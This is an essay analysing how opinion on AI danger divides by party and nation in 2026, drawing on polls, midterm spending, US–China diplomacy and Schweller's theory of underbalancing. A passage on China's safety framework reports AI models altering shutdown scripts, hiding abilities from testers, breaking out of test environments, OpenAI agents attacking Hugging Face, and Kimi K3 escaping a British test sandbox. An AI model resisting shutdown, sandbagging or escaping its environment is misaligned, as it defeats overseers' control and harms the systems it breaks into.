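Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Trump, and Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sides with the Democrats, spoke at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on September 15. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for controls on AI, organized the event. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that both men warned of potentially catastrophic risks and attacked the power of AI companies. Sanders said that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue.

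Sanders and Bannon proposed very different remedies, as Curi (2026) shows in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. It would be hard to do both, because China has little reason to sign a treaty with a government that is trying to keep it from developing AI. They also disagreed about who should act. Sanders wanted Congress to act and was about to introduce a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Bannon preferred an order from Trump, since legislation would be complicated and slow.

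The event is still evidence against the third premise in its simplest form. A conservative who fears AI danger can point to Bannon without having to agree with a Democrat. When prominent people on both sides give the same warning, voters can't tell from the warning alone which side it belongs to.

But it was a weaker signal than Reagan's support for the ozone treaty, because Reagan was president, whereas Bannon holds no office and was disagreeing with a president whom most Republicans support. Sanders may also have undone some of the effect by calling Trump's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing" in the same speech. If Merkley and Stecula are right about backlash, a Republican who saw only that clip may have become less worried about AI.

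Climate politics had a similar joint appeal in 2008, when Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, appeared with the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, in a television advertisement calling for action on climate change. Three years later, when Gingrich was running for president, he called it the dumbest thing he had done in years. Politicians can quickly abandon a joint appeal once they need the votes of people who dislike it. Bannon isn't running for office, so he may find it easier to keep his position, but he also has less power to put it into effect.

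### What people think of the companies

The heads of AI companies also send signals, and opinions of some of these companies have begun to divide by party. The polling firm Harris asks Americans each year about the reputations of 100 highly visible companies. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point in 2026, and it ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

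The small gap between Republicans' and Democrats' views of Anthropic is surprising. Earlier in 2026, the company angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Its head, Dario Amodei, had also become one of the best-known advocates of a slowdown. If Republicans had come to see warnings about AI as left-wing, they should have thought less of Anthropic than Democrats did. But perhaps they hadn't noticed who was giving the warnings. In Navigator Research's October survey, 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Amodei and 65% with Altman.

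People's opinions of a company don't reliably show how much they fear its technology. A Republican who trusts OpenAI might stop worrying because they assume the company will keep its systems under control, or start worrying because they believe Altman when he asks for a slowdown. Some Democrats who distrust OpenAI may think it is reckless enough to build something dangerous, while others think it exaggerates what it can build. A 12-point difference in reputation could come from any mix of these views, and may also reflect things unrelated to danger, such as which executives seem close to Trump.

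Musk is better placed than Altman or Amodei to warn Republicans about AI. He is much better known, and his net favorability among Republicans is +31 points, although most Americans dislike him. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that he was also by far the largest donor in the midterms, giving more than $400 million. But although he supported a slowdown, his large donations mostly helped the party of a president who opposes one.

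### Which party people trust with AI

A party has issue ownership when voters think it handles an issue better than its rival does. Republicans have long had this reputation on crime, for example, and Democrats on health care. If Democrats owned AI danger, they would gain by raising it at every election, and Republicans would have a reason to change the subject or play the danger down.

In September 2026, pollsters disagreed about which party had the advantage on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll put Republicans ahead 42% to 40%, within the margin of error, as Rothschild (2026) reports in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. Republicans led on no other issue in that poll. About a week later, Rasmussen Reports gave Democrats a "significant advantage" in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. Democrats also led by 13 points in Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control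 Of U.S. House* (2026).

Other pollsters also found that many people chose neither party. The Washington Times (2026) reports an NBC News poll in which a third of voters called both parties inadequate on AI and another 24% saw little difference between them. Labow reports that 39% of adults in the September AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to do a good job. The table lists five polls by date, with the last column calculated by subtraction.

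| Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, February–March | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| AP-NORC, September | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Navigator Research, October | 32% | 23% | 45% |

The size of the last column probably depends mostly on how the question is asked. Many people choose "neither" when a pollster offers it, but without that option they may name whichever party they generally prefer. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% of voters wanted Democrats to win the House and 39% wanted Republicans to. Each party did about 10 points worse on AI than on that question, so the Democratic lead was nearly the same on both. The Democrats' lead on AI may therefore reflect little more than their general popularity that year.

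This does not explain the Siena result, because Democrats led on every other issue in that poll. Timing might explain it. The Siena results came out two days after Trump's remarks in Ireland, so most of the interviews must have taken place before he spoke, whereas Rasmussen's began three days afterward. Voters might have moved away from the Republicans when Trump rejected a slowdown. But the AP-NORC poll, which was later than both, found the parties level. The three polls used different questions and samples, so comparing them can't establish whether anything changed that month.

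Polls show that neither party owned the issue of AI by the autumn of 2026. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reported that 51% of adults in July agreed with neither party's policies on AI. Navigator Research found that 44% trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration. People who don't know which party to trust with AI are less likely to treat an opinion about its danger as a sign of party loyalty. They are also open to the first party that convinces them it can handle the issue.

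Voters who trust a party on "AI" may not have AI danger in mind. One may trust Republicans to beat China and another may trust Democrats to protect jobs, without either having thought about a system that escapes human control.

### Money in the midterms

Three networks of donors spent heavily on AI politics in the November 2026 elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with the candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes who funded them and what they wanted.

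| Network | Main sources of money | Aim | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman | One federal law that overrides state AI laws | Lost three competitive races, won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for leading AI companies, with both parties behind them | Its Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost |
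| Populists (Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together) | AI industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI industry money a liability, and make Democrats the party that opposes it | Every candidate they targeted lost |

By November 6, super PACs on the industry's side had spent $27.9 million, and those of the other two networks had spent a combined $44.4 million. Curi reports that Public First and Leading the Future had together spent more than $50 million by election day, so Public First accounted for at least about $22 million of the $44.4 million.

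Leading the Future and Public First did not simply divide their support by party. Each had one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. A voter there who wanted strict rules for AI and chose a candidate based on these groups' support would have voted Republican.

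Their advertisements also mostly avoided AI, as Curi notes, so most of them gave viewers no signal about AI danger. The money could still influence politicians, who know who paid for the advertisements and why. A member of Congress might vote against a safety bill to avoid facing a hostile super PAC at the next election, even if no voter in the district has changed their mind.

The populists did want voters to think about AI. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together ran advertisements attacking candidates over their positions on it, and they hoped to make AI a Democratic issue. Of the three networks, theirs did the most to tie AI to a party. But Gage says they object to who controls AI, not to the technology itself. Voters who accept that message would be angry at AI companies and their donors without necessarily fearing that a system could escape everyone's control.

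All 11 of the populists' targets lost, but that count includes Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so ten people were defeated. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and many of them might have lost even if nobody had mentioned AI. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so his defeat is harder to attribute to a Democratic wave, but one race is weak evidence of the groups' influence.

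Public First's results have the same problem. Gage names nine candidates it supported. All four Democrats won, but of the five Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska did. A Democratic wave could have produced this pattern even if the advertisements had no effect. Leading the Future backed Republicans who lost competitive races for a Senate seat in South Carolina and House seats in Montana and North Carolina. Those losses fit a bad year for Republicans as well as they fit a revolt against the AI industry. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare these candidates with others from the same party, in similar districts, whom no AI group had helped or attacked.

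In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. By contrast, only 2% of respondents in Puck's July survey named AI as the country's biggest issue. The exit poll didn't ask voters to rank AI against the cost of living, and it combined AI and data centers in one question, so many of the 56% may have been thinking about a data center near them.

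Local votes on data centers had the clearest results of the election, with voters in ten states going against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Superville and Tang report that Americans in both parties object to data centers because they take up farmland, use water and raise electricity bills. A town can avoid those problems by keeping a data center out, but if the company builds it in the next county instead, the town is no safer from an AI system that escapes control.

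These votes are evidence about the power of party leaders. Trump kept supporting data centers while candidates from both parties distanced themselves from them, and opposition among Republican voters rose. So Republicans will break with Trump on AI when they can see the cost on a monthly bill, but it is less certain that they would do so over a danger they can't see.

### Who gains from a split

An industry that faces a hostile majority may only need to bring opinion closer to an even split, rather than win a majority over. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models this idea mathematically, with a ruling elite that could be a government or any group with the means to shape opinion.

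The elite chooses between two policies. Circumstances determine which one it prefers in each period, and it doesn't know what it will prefer next time. It can carry out a policy only if at least half of the public supports it. It can also change people's minds, but each additional person costs more than the last. Kunievsky measures polarization by how close opinion is to an even split. If *p* is the share of the public that supports one of the policies, and *p′* is the share after the elite has done its persuading, the main result is

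|*p′* − ½| ≤ |*p* − ½|.

In words, the elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards 50%, and never away from it.

Suppose that getting its way is worth 1 to the elite and that changing the minds of a share *x* of the public costs 10*x*². If 70% oppose its policy, the elite has to win over 20% of the public to reach half. This costs 10 × 0.2² = 0.4, which is less than 1, so the elite pays. It stops at half because further support would cost more and gain nothing. If 90% are opposed, it has to win over 40%, which costs 10 × 0.4² = 1.6, so it gives up. But if new technology halves the cost of persuasion, winning over that 40% costs only 0.8, so the elite pays.

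An elite with majority support can also gain from division, because it may want the opposite policy later. Suppose 70% of the public supports its policy today, and the elite has an even chance of changing its mind in the next and final period, which it values at 90% of the present one. The elite then does best by paying to reduce support for its current policy to about 64%, so that a reversal would be cheaper.

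However, the elite has reason to build a larger majority if an opponent with opposite aims will hold power next, because a divided public is easy for that opponent to win over. With the same numbers, the elite would now raise its support from 70% to about 82%, where the opponent would have to spend as much to reverse the majority as it would gain. When Kunievsky extends the contest over many periods, a large majority no longer protects the elite if persuasion takes few resources, and opinion moves back towards an even split.

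Kunievsky's model includes AI only as a tool that makes persuasion cheaper, and was not built to describe opinion about AI. The model also contains no parties, so the imaginary societies Arden and Breck would count as equally polarized, although the party gap was far wider in Breck. In the United States, opponents of a new law usually don't need half the public, because 41 senators can block most bills. A company that wants no new rules may therefore be content to leave opinion as it is.

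Whether a group gains from a party split depends on whether it wants to stop a law or pass one. Leading the Future wants Congress to override state AI laws, and it would need votes from both parties, especially after the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a ban on such laws. Public First has the opposite aim but also needs both parties. Neither group would benefit if Congress split strictly along party lines on AI. Both support candidates from both parties, which fits this interest, and nothing in their spending suggests a plan to divide the public.

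The populists and some Democratic candidates have more to gain. In the Quinnipiac poll, 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI, so a party known for providing them could expect to gain votes. Republicans could compete for the same voters, and some have already been less enthusiastic about unrestrained AI than Trump. But if Democrats believe that attacking AI money won them seats in the midterms, more of them will do it in 2028, without waiting for a careful study of what decided those races. That could set off the kind of backlash among Republican voters that Merkley and Stecula describe.

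## Division between nations, above all the United States and China

The fourth premise is that views on AI danger will divide by national allegiance as well as by party. This could happen if people in different countries fear different things, if their governments want different things, or if governments interpret each other's warnings as hostile moves.

Evidence could in principle bring together two publics that fear different things, but governments can have conflicting interests even when everyone agrees about the danger. For example, the country that leads in AI might want a treaty that stops all development today, while the country in second place would want to catch up first.

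Suspicion can prevent shared recognition even if both publics are afraid. The company that built a dangerous system would hold most of the evidence about it, so a foreign government might have to learn of the danger from its rival. Suppose the US government announces that an American company has built a system it can barely contain, and asks every country to stop building such systems. Chinese officials may think the US would give this warning whether or not it was true, to slow China down. If so, under Bayes' rule, the warning should not change their estimate of the danger.

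Suspicion can also block action by two governments that already recognize the danger. In an invented example, each government values a joint slowdown at 4, racing while the other slows at 3, a race between both at 2, and slowing alone at 0. If it thinks the other will slow with probability *q*, it expects 4*q* from slowing and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2, from racing. Slowing is better only if *q* is above two thirds. Two governments that both prefer a joint slowdown will therefore race if each sees only a 50% chance that the other will slow. Opinion polls in either country would not reveal this problem.

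### What people in different countries want

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide the most useful comparison that includes China. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, with at least 2,000 in each. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Across all seven countries, putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, about four times the effect of either other feature.

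| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | International or national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| China | Leaned towards safety, not statistically significant | Government | National |
| Germany and the UK | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
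| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |

People in China do not seem opposed to restraining AI. Support for regulating it at all was highest in China, the UK and the United States. But the survey found no clear preference in China for safety over innovation, and any such preference is probably weak, since a sample of 2,036 people would likely have shown a strong one. The American and Chinese publics were also the only two that did not favor international rules, and a treaty would need their countries most.

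The Chinese figures deserve some caution because a commercial company recruited the participants by quota, not at random, and people in China may hesitate to tell a pollster anything that sounds like criticism of the state. Still, the participants preferred national rules even though their government campaigns for global ones, so they were not just repeating its position. A larger problem is that the questions were about work, policing and war, not AI escaping human control.

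Other surveys find that people in China are much more optimistic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese participants and 39% of Americans thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. But Ipsos cautions that its Chinese participants are more urban, educated and affluent than the country's population as a whole. The question was also about products, not the dangers of AI.

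Pew's 2025 study of 25 countries, summarized in IP CloseUp's *GOP and Dem Voters are Equally Concerned About A.I*, did not include China, but it shows that opinion on AI varies widely even among countries on good terms with each other. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. About half were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, but only 16% were in South Korea. The United States and South Korea are military allies, yet the gap of about 34 points between them is larger than any gap on AI between the American parties in the polls above. This suggests that fear of AI does not follow national allegiance.

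Governments may care less about safety than their publics do. Lundgren and Tallberg found that participants with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than others. Most senior officials come from this group. Left-right ideology made no difference to the kind of regulation participants wanted.

### Whom Americans trust to regulate AI

In March 2025, Pew asked 3,605 American adults whether they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop break down the answers by party.

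| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the United States | 36% | 54% | 18 |
| Trust the European Union | 54% | 33% | 21 |
| Distrust China | 73% | 81% | 8 |

Two months after Trump returned to office, Democrats trusted the European Union more than the United States. The parties disagreed most about the EU and least about China, which large majorities of both parties distrusted.

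American politicians who want an agreement with China on AI must persuade voters in both parties who doubt that China can regulate the technology. That doubt matters less if inspectors can check what China is doing. Someone who doubts the competence of China's regulators may still support a treaty that lets outsiders count the chips in Chinese data centers.

### Fear of AI and fear of falling behind

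For a Politico poll, the London firm Public First (not the American donor network of the same name) surveyed 2,064 American adults online from September 13 to 15, 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reports that respondents were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce that risk.

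Respondents also answered a simpler question about whether to pause AI development because AI was already good enough, or continue because more advanced AI could bring large benefits. The figures by 2024 presidential vote come from The Express Tribune and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

| Answer | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
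| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Pause development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Continue development | 31% | 28% | 40% |

Landymore concludes that Americans largely agree about the threat but are split over what to do. This exaggerates the contrast between the two groups of voters, who were 10 points apart on the danger and 14 points apart on a pause. The four-point difference between those gaps is well within sampling error for groups of this size. Slightly more Trump voters favored a pause than opposed one.

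Mentioning a foreign rival does not always divide people in this way. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh stricter regulation against the possibility of losing America's lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority still chose regulation. "Stricter regulation" may sound milder than "slow down", which could explain the difference from Politico's poll. The polls were also taken five months apart, and Trump rejected a slowdown on the first day of Politico's.

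How important people consider the race itself also depends on the question. Most Americans see U.S. leadership in AI as crucial, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the September AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called human control an extremely or very important aim, while slightly less than half said the same of competing with China. Americans seem to want both human control and U.S. leadership, and a politician can get a different answer by choosing which to mention.

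Many people don't think the United States leads in AI. In a July 2026 Pew Research Center survey, three times as many Americans said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was, although many were unsure. Futurism describes a Public First poll in which people in 11 of 15 countries thought China had overtaken the United States. But China's best models trail America's by several months or more, as the American think tank Brookings notes. Someone who wrongly believes that China is ahead may see an American slowdown as giving up the race.

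The rivalry adds to the party division in the United States because it lets Trump's supporters oppose a slowdown without denying the danger. In the Politico poll, his voters were especially likely to make keeping a lead over China the top priority. A treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI, such as the one Sanders proposed, would also require Republicans to rely on a government that 81% of them distrust on this subject. Solution aversion could then lead them to doubt the danger too, though it does not seem to have done so by mid-September, when 60% of Trump voters still saw at least a moderate risk.

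When Trump himself negotiates with Xi about AI, Republicans have less reason to think that talking to China about AI's risks is disloyal.

### What governments have signed

The United States and China have already endorsed the same description of AI danger. In November 2023, at a summit in England, they joined 26 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration. It recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, including through unintended problems of control. But the declaration was not binding, and later documents show less agreement.

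| Document | United States | China | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Catastrophic harm and problems of control |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Mostly access, fairness and sustainability |
| Trump–Xi agreement, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Talks on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents |
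| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents |

Signatures on the statement from the 2025 Paris AI summit are a poor measure of which governments fear AI, because a government could refuse to sign if it thought the text too cautious or not cautious enough. The United States refused, and its vice president, JD Vance, said at the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the statement did too little about national security. China signed, but the statement barely addressed catastrophe.

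Only six countries, among them France and Canada, signed the Paris Call, which sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, appealed to all countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. China is likely to prefer that approach, since it wants the UN to be the main forum for governing AI. But in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

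The European Union has gone further in law. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among them. The EU can enforce these rules on any company that wants to sell there, but not on a company or government that builds a system elsewhere and keeps it for its own use.

### What China says about losing control

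Chinese officials have described AI danger in more detail than the Trump administration has. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces their statements. In a September 2024 safety framework, they said future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In a 2025 version, they added that AI's intelligence might make a sudden leap first. In July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". He repeated the point to Trump at the White House that September, calling it a responsibility of the two leading AI powers, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026).

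The latest version, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), appeared on September 14. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that people may lose the ability to predict or control where this leads. It also describes models that altered shutdown scripts to keep running, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to get a better score. The last description closely matches a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Chinese officials were apparently willing to treat American reports of dangerous behavior as evidence.

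But the same framework calls innovation the first priority, and it lists some countries' export controls among the risks of AI because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. An American reader may find a trade complaint strange in a document about safety, but the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which partly explains it. A government that uses one word for both can sincerely see a chip embargo and a runaway AI system as the same kind of problem. It can also use a shared fear of runaway AI to argue for ending the embargo.

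Official documents can't show how much China would give up to reduce the danger. A government can write about loss of control without giving anything up, and doing so makes China look responsible while Trump is dismissing the risk. China has also issued guidelines telling the developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and reverse improper behavior. These guidelines place more demands on companies, but none of these measures would slow the development of more capable systems.

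### The Chinese and American arguments

From the Chinese point of view, the United States is asking a competitor to stop while keeping its own advantage. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and American companies own the most capable models. On this view, safety rules written by the United States would make a temporary lead permanent. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that no single country or company could solve the problem alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). According to Brookings, Chinese policymakers aim to use AI in factories, hospitals and government, not to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across nearly all tasks). If so, they may not see themselves as being in the race that Americans describe.

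Chinese officials also see American AI as a danger. On September 13, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. Chinese developers argue that open models, which anyone can download and inspect, help people defend themselves. Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese open model to analyze the attack by OpenAI's agents when more restricted American models proved less useful. But anyone can also modify an open model and remove its safeguards, as the Chinese framework acknowledges. In August, a Chinese model, Kimi K3, got past the restrictions of a British government test environment.

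American advocates of racing think the worst outcome is for an authoritarian government to have the most powerful technology. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports that Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a congressional hearing that AI would transform every battlefield and government. He thinks the country with the best models and computing infrastructure will probably win the 21st century. Advocates who also fear AI danger can argue that a country needs a large lead to have time to be careful.

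If the leading country slows its AI development until its rival catches up, the extra time it gains equals its lead, however much it slows. At the hearing, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said people used to put China about seven months behind. Suppose that is still right, and the United States slows to half speed while China continues as before. After 14 months, the United States has made seven months of progress and China has made 14, so they are level, and the United States has gained seven months for safety work. If the United States slowed to three-quarters speed instead, China would catch up after 28 months. The United States would have made 21 months of progress by then, so it would again gain seven months.

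Supporters of a slowdown therefore disagree partly about how much time safety work needs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A seven-month lead would provide only part of that time, and the other five to 17 months would have to come from somewhere else. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier,” Part 2*, thinks that safety work needs many years and therefore probably an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause research first, partly to show China that it is serious. In the example with two governments, a pause that requires sacrifice should raise China's estimate of *q*, the chance that the United States will slow down, but only if China sees the pause as sincere rather than as a sign of weakness.

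### One essay, two accusations

The response to Amodei's essay shows how people treat a warning about AI as a move in the rivalry between the United States and China. Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries slow down together and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the world and that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

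The next day the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to contain China. On September 14 Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Two days later the British magazine UnHerd published the opposite accusation in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026). Each side objected to the part of the plan that would put it at a disadvantage, the Global Times to the chip restrictions and Leavy to the slowdown.

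Amodei had combined a warning about a shared danger with a proposal that would hurt China, so someone in Beijing could reasonably distrust the warning. Lizzi Lee, a specialist on China at the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. But the proposal on chips may have reassured Americans about China, and without it more of them might have agreed with Leavy.

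The Chinese government rejected the plan but did not deny the danger. It published its framework the same day Guo complained of fearmongering, and the next day Guo called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control. So far, suspicion has divided the two governments more over remedies than over whether there is a danger.

Two weeks after the essay appeared, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements, which are nearly the same except that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New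 AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

The agreement is modest. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, and neither government promised to slow AI development. A channel for incidents could still matter, because officials could use it to warn each other before a newspaper or company turns the incident into an accusation. It would be of little use if the recipients thought the warning was a trick.

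### The dispute over distillation

Mistrust between the United States and China extends to distillation, a common technique that trains one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is often a legitimate way to make a cheap model, but a company can also use it to copy a competitor's. In early September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use the technique, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

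The dispute began over property, but each side can easily extend it to safety. An American official might argue that a copied model can have the original's abilities without its safeguards, which would be a reason for everyone to worry, including people in China. But a Chinese official would hear this from a government that had just accused Chinese companies of theft, on behalf of American companies that would profit if the copying stopped. And an American who thinks Chinese developers steal models may assume that China's safety promises are worthless too.

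The two governments were still able to talk about AI's risks later that month, so mistrust does not always spread in this way. The quarrel may have made Chinese commentators more hostile to Amodei's essay, which appeared only days after the accusation. The editorial's complaint about containment doesn't prove this, because his support for chip restrictions is enough to explain their reaction. The dispute is weak evidence that mistrust over one subject prevents agreement on another, although a few weeks is a short test and the September agreement required little of either side.

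The accusation also weakens one American argument for racing. If Chinese companies keep up partly by learning from American models, they will have less to learn when those models improve more slowly. An American slowdown would then slow China too, and China would need more than seven months to close a seven-month lead. The United States therefore has less to lose by slowing down if China depends heavily on copying.

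## Whether divided opinion prevents a common response

The last premise of the worry is that division stops people from recognizing AI danger, or from acting on it, in the time available. Divided countries have failed to answer threats before, but rivals who agreed on almost nothing else have also restrained a shared danger. Agreement has not always led to action, either. By December 2026 Congress had passed no general AI safety law, even though most Democrats and most Republicans wanted strict rules. How much harm division does depends on who is divided and what the response requires of them.

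### How a state fails to answer a threat

Traditional theories of international relations predict that a state facing a dangerous rival will build up its forces or look for allies. Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, asks why states sometimes underbalance instead. They may fail to recognize the threat, choose not to react, or respond with half measures.

Schweller's book of the same name explains this with four conditions inside the state. Elite consensus is agreement among leading politicians and officials about the nature and extent of the threat. Elite cohesion is their ability to work together, which they may lack even when they agree. Social cohesion is how far ordinary people accept one another, and the state, as their own. The last condition is how easily the government, or the whole system of government, could fall. Leaders' agreement and cohesion mainly affect whether the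 state is willing to act, while social cohesion and the government's security affect whether it can raise money and soldiers. A prime minister who sees a threat clearly may still put off buying tanks if the tax needed to pay for them would bring down the government.

Stangler's review of *Unanswered Threats* quotes a demanding definition of underbalancing from the book, which requires that nobody can appease the aggressor and that the state's own efforts are essential to stopping it. AI danger could fit this definition. A system that had escaped control might have no reason to bargain, and the few countries whose companies build the most capable models could not leave it to others to stop the system.

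### France in the 1930s

One of Schweller's cases is France before the Second World War, where left and right disagreed about which foreign power was the enemy. In the early 1930s, most of the French right distrusted Germany, while much of the left hoped for disarmament. Events at home then changed many people's views of the threats abroad. In February 1934, right-wing leagues rioted outside parliament, and about 15 people died. Socialists, Communists and the center-left Radicals responded by forming the Popular Front, which won the 1936 election and made the Socialist Léon Blum prime minister.

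The left now saw Hitler as an ally of the fascists it was fighting in France, and many of its leaders wanted Soviet help against Germany. Many conservatives thought the Soviet Union and the French Communists were the greater danger, and that a war with Germany would end in revolution. Some preferred "Hitler to Blum". A pact with the Soviet Union passed the lower house by 353 votes to 164 in early 1936, but French governments never turned it into a working military alliance. That March, German troops marched into the Rhineland, a border region the peace treaties had closed to them. The French government, a few weeks from an election, protested but did not send troops.

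The table compares France with the United States. Schweller did not write about AI, so the last column is only an application of his theory.

| Condition | France in the mid-1930s | The United States on AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite consensus | Low, with no agreement on the main enemy | Low, with a president who rejects warnings that politicians in both parties have given |
| Elite cohesion | Low, with more than a dozen governments between 1932 and 1938 | Low on most subjects, somewhat higher on AI |
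| Social cohesion | Low, with riots and mass strikes | Strong dislike between the parties, but majorities of both worried about AI |
| Vulnerability | High, because parliament could remove a government at any time | Low, because presidents serve fixed terms |

The resemblance is closest in the first row. If a pollster had asked the French in 1936 whether a foreign power threatened their country, the answers might have shown wide agreement and hidden the dispute over which power it was. A poll of Americans about AI danger could mislead in the same way.

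Social cohesion probably matters less for restraining AI than it did for France in resisting Germany. A French government needed millions of soldiers and a great deal of tax money from people who distrusted it. An American government would need inspectors and lawyers to restrain a handful of AI companies, and most citizens would not have to do anything.

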